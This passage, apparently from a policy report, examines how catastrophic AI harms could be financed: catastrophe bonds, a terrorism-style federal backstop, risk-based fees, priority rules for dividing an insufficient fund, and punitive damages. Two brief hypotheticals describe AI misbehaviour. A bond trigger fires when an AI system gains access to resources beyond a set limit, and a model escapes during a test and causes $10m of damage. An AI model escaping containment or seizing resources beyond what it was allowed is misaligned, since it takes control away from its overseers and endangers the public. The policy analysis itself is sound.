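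In January 2026 Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI in an article for AI Frontiers. They estimated that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is new and hard to measure, making the coupon 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m would support bonds worth about $350m to $500m. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5bn within years, particularly if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

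Even $5bn of bonds would raise the share of a $125bn loss that victims recover by only four percentage points, from 43% to 47%. At a 10% coupon, the developers would pay $500m a year. Putting another $5bn of their own money into the fund would cost them about the same: $400m in lost returns and, on Reti and Weil's estimate of the risk, $100m in expected losses. At a 14% coupon, the bonds would cost $200m a year more than using their own money. The bonds' main advantage is that they bring in money from outside the AI industry.

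Reti and Weil also want the bonds to make developers more careful. Part of each coupon would depend on an independent safety rating, which they call a Catastrophic Risk Index. If a better rating cut the coupon on a $1bn bond from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $40m a year.

#### What would release the money

Bonds that cover hurricanes can use a measurement such as wind speed as the trigger, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Reti and Weil consider using a court award or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. A third option, a trigger based on total losses across the industry, would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible but give each developer less reason to be careful. They would prefer to start with a mixture, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to release it.

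According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond because there is no accepted trigger. Events that are easy to observe, such as an outage or the withdrawal of a model, may have little to do with the size of the losses. A bond that paid out whenever a developer took a model offline for three days would pay after a harmless software fault, but not after an attack on a power grid if the model stayed online.

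#### Whether investors could judge the risk

Investors in catastrophe bonds would know far less about a model than the developer selling the bonds. Trout and colleagues point out that someone would still have to assess the risk, which is expensive, so bonds cannot replace inspectors and insurers. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market, where the risks are also hard to measure.

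Reti and Weil reply that developers would have to publish measures of their risk and accept outside audits before anyone would buy the bonds. They add that a failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The point about audits is good, but the second point is weaker because investors might stay away only because they did not understand the contract or suspected that the developer was hiding something.

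Investors would also lose their money just as shares in AI companies were falling. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Hedge funds could do that easily, though the cost would reduce their earnings from the bond. Reti has a commercial interest in the idea because he heads Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile page, *Daniel Reti*.

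### How the government shares terrorism losses

Only a government could add hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States already promises to do so for terrorism. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59bn in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two thirds of it. Since 2002, a government program has required insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover again, and the government has promised to pay part of the claims after a major attack. Carpenter and colleagues want to copy the program's yearly pricing exercise for AI.

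The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how the government shares insured terrorism losses with insurers. Before the government pays anything, the Treasury Secretary must certify that an attack was an act of terrorism, and insured losses for the year must exceed $200m. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before on the relevant policies. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. An insurer with $10bn of premiums and $7bn of claims would pay the first $2bn and another $1bn of the rest, and the government would pay $4bn. Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for insured losses above $100bn in a year.

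Insurers pay nothing for this promise in advance. After an attack, the government recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. If an attack cost insurers $30bn and the government $20bn, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of the government's share, or $28bn.

The Treasury is required to recover the government's payments only if insurers' own payments fall below a threshold, which is $58.7bn for 2026. If an attack cost insurers $60bn and the government $30bn, the Treasury could choose whether to recover anything. Taxpayers are therefore most likely to bear the government's share of the cost after the largest attacks.

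None of this has been tested, because the government has never certified an attack (Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026)). The program was meant to last three years, until private insurers could manage alone, but Congress has renewed it four times. In June 2026 the House voted to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034 (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)). A public backstop for AI would probably be just as hard to end.

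The government's share of the risk might at least shrink over time. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that every renewal of the federal terrorism insurance program up to 2015 reduced the government's share. The insurers' deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. But Congress missed the 2014 renewal deadline, and the program lapsed for 12 days. An AI disaster during a similar lapse would leave victims without the money they had been counting on.

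The existing program would cover few AI disasters. The law covers an attack only if an individual carried it out to coerce the public or influence the US government. An attack by criminals who used A's model to demand a ransom would not meet that test, and an attack by an AI agent that acted without instructions probably would not either.

#### Evidence of moral hazard

A free government promise may encourage insurers to take more risk. *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) used data on hundreds of companies' policies to compare terrorism cover with ordinary property cover, which had no government support. It found that insurers spread their risks much less widely for terrorism, and described this as "tentative evidence for moral hazard". The caution is justified because the two kinds of cover differ in other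 ways. The study examined how insurers choose their customers, so it cannot show whether building owners took fewer precautions.

People who expect the government to rescue them have less reason to buy insurance, a problem known as charity hazard. Trout argues, however, that the terrorism program and the nuclear scheme have reduced this problem by getting more businesses to insure privately. Between 60% and nearly 80% of the market now has terrorism cover, depending on the measure.

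Neither finding is much evidence of how AI developers would behave. A building owner can do little to prevent terrorism, whereas a developer decides how dangerous a model to build and how thoroughly to test it. A free backstop could therefore do more harm in AI than it has done in terrorism insurance.

### Backstops for AI

The think tank CSIS recommends a federal backstop for AI disasters modeled on the nuclear scheme rather than the terrorism program. The government would pay last, and the example fund could serve as the industry layer that pays before it.

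CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but hold it back until an incident database shows which losses insurers cannot cover. That would avoid an unnecessary subsidy, though a disaster could come first. The government would then have to improvise a rescue, as Hong Kong's did in 1987.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, specifying the type of failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies it. CSIS bases this advice on a dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn of losses, and did not settle until January 2024.

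Some legal scholars expect private insurance for AI to develop without help. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But developers could become less careful as soon as the government promised the backstop, even if it never had to pay.

Charging developers for the promise would address this. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout argues that developers already have a guarantee they do not pay for, because no government can credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue an essential industry. Trout's plan would charge them a risk-based fee for it. Suppose the government covers A's losses between $53.5bn and $125bn, and A has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $125bn loss. The expected cost to taxpayers is about $358m a year. If the fee equalled that cost, halving the risk would reduce A's fee to about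 $179m.

This is a better basis for a backstop than the free promise in the terrorism program, but only if the fee is roughly right. The backstop would turn a vague expectation of help into a legal right, so a fee of $50m would give A a subsidy of about $300m a year. The government could correct some of the error afterwards by recovering its money from the industry, as it would after a terrorist attack. Recovering 140% of the $71.5bn would mean collecting about $100bn, or $10bn a year for ten years. Developers would pass some of that on to their customers.

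### Sharing out too little money

If neither investors nor the government covers the shortfall, somebody has to decide which victims get the $53.5bn. Suppose the $125bn of claims consists of $25bn for deaths and injuries, $60bn for damaged property and $40bn for lost business. The table compares three rules for dividing the money. The last column assumes that companies claim for lost business first, then property owners claim, then injured people.

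| Type of claim | Amount owed | Equal percentage | Deaths and injuries first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | $25bn | $10.7bn | $25bn | $0 |
| Damaged property | $60bn | $25.7bn | $28.5bn | $13.5bn |
| Lost business | $40bn | $17.1bn | $0 | $40bn |
| Total | $125bn | $53.5bn | $53.5bn | $53.5bn |

Paying claims in the order they arrive is the simplest rule and the least fair. It favours companies with lawyers and good records over patients in hospital. It would also start a rush to claim as soon as people suspected the money might run out.

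Paying every claimant the same percentage of their losses (pro rata) treats every dollar of loss equally. The terrorism program uses a version of this rule. If insured losses seem likely to exceed $100bn, the U.S. Department of the Treasury determines what share of the total each insurer should pay. If losses were $150bn, the $100bn would cover two thirds of them.

The operator cannot calculate the final percentage until it knows the total value of claims, but it can pay part of each claim before then. If it expects a total between $100bn and $200bn, it could pay about 27% of each claim even at the top of that range. It could therefore pay everyone 25% immediately and the rest of their share later.

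An AI fund should probably pay for deaths and injuries first, because a company can survive a bad year more easily than a family can pay for lifelong care. The operator could then divide the remaining $28.5bn pro rata between property and lost business, so that both groups would receive 28.5% of their claims. It should also make insurers wait until uninsured people have received their share. An insurer that has paid for a burnt-out house can usually recover the money from whoever caused the fire, but it collected premiums for taking that risk.

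The law should set the order of payment before a disaster. Afterwards, every group would lobby to be paid first, and the developers would have no reason to care which group won because they would owe $53.5bn in any case.

### Harms that money cannot repair

A fund cannot compensate people who die, only support their families. If an engineered disease killed a million people, $53.5bn would come to $53,500 for each death, with nothing left for survivors who fell ill or lost their jobs.

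If everybody died, there would be no claimants, courts or developers left, so an insurer could sell cover against human extinction very cheaply, knowing it would never have to pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that even governments are judgment-proof against such a disaster. Neither a larger fund nor a public backstop would give a developer any more reason to prevent extinction.

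A payment could still affect the developer's behaviour if it came before any disaster. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and the government values each life at $10m. The expected harm is $80bn, or $10 per person. If the developer had to pay $80bn to go ahead, it would have a strong reason to make the model safer first. The government could then give each person $10, since they bear the risk.

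#### The case for a price

Ordinary liability has no effect if a disaster leaves nobody alive to sue, but a fee applies before training starts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* adds that a fee turns an uncertain future cost into a definite one today. Developers would also learn from the survey used to set the fee which dangers worried experts most, and so what they had to fix to pay less.

Weil has suggested another way to charge developers for these risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages when a developer's model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If one of A's models escaped during a test and did $10m of damage, a court might order A to pay another $1bn because of what the model could have done. A shared fund would have to exclude these damages, since otherwise B, C, D and E would pay part of A's punishment.

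Trout objects that this would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts would also have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a much larger one, and Trout expects companies to respond by hiring better lawyers rather than doing more safety work. These are serious problems, but Weil's method has the advantage of starting from something that actually happened, while a fee depends entirely on forecasts. The two could work together, with the fee covering dangers that give no warning.

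#### The case against relying on one

Nobody knows the chance of extinction well enough to set the fee. With the same value per life, a one-in-100-million chance gives a fee of $0.8bn, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives $8 trillion. A rich developer would hardly notice the lower fee, while no company could pay the higher one, so it would amount to a ban. Experts can differ by that much, and averaging their answers in a survey would produce a precise number that is no more reliable.

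Pricing mistakes would also be impossible to correct. If an insurer charges too little to cover house fires, it soon sees more claims than it expected and raises its prices. A government that charged too little for the risk of extinction might see nothing wrong for 20 years, and then have no chance to adjust the fee.

A fee also gives people no way to withhold consent to the risk. Most people accept small risks from strangers, such as aircraft flying overhead, without being asked. But many would refuse to take $10 in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance that they and everyone they know would die. People in other countries might not receive the $10 at all. The government might also come to depend on the income and become reluctant to stop the training runs that produced it.

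Trout hopes the fee would help regulators by producing better estimates of the risks, and does not intend it to replace regulation. This is sensible, because a licensing authority could refuse a training run it thought too dangerous, whereas under a fee alone the run would go ahead if the developer could afford to pay.
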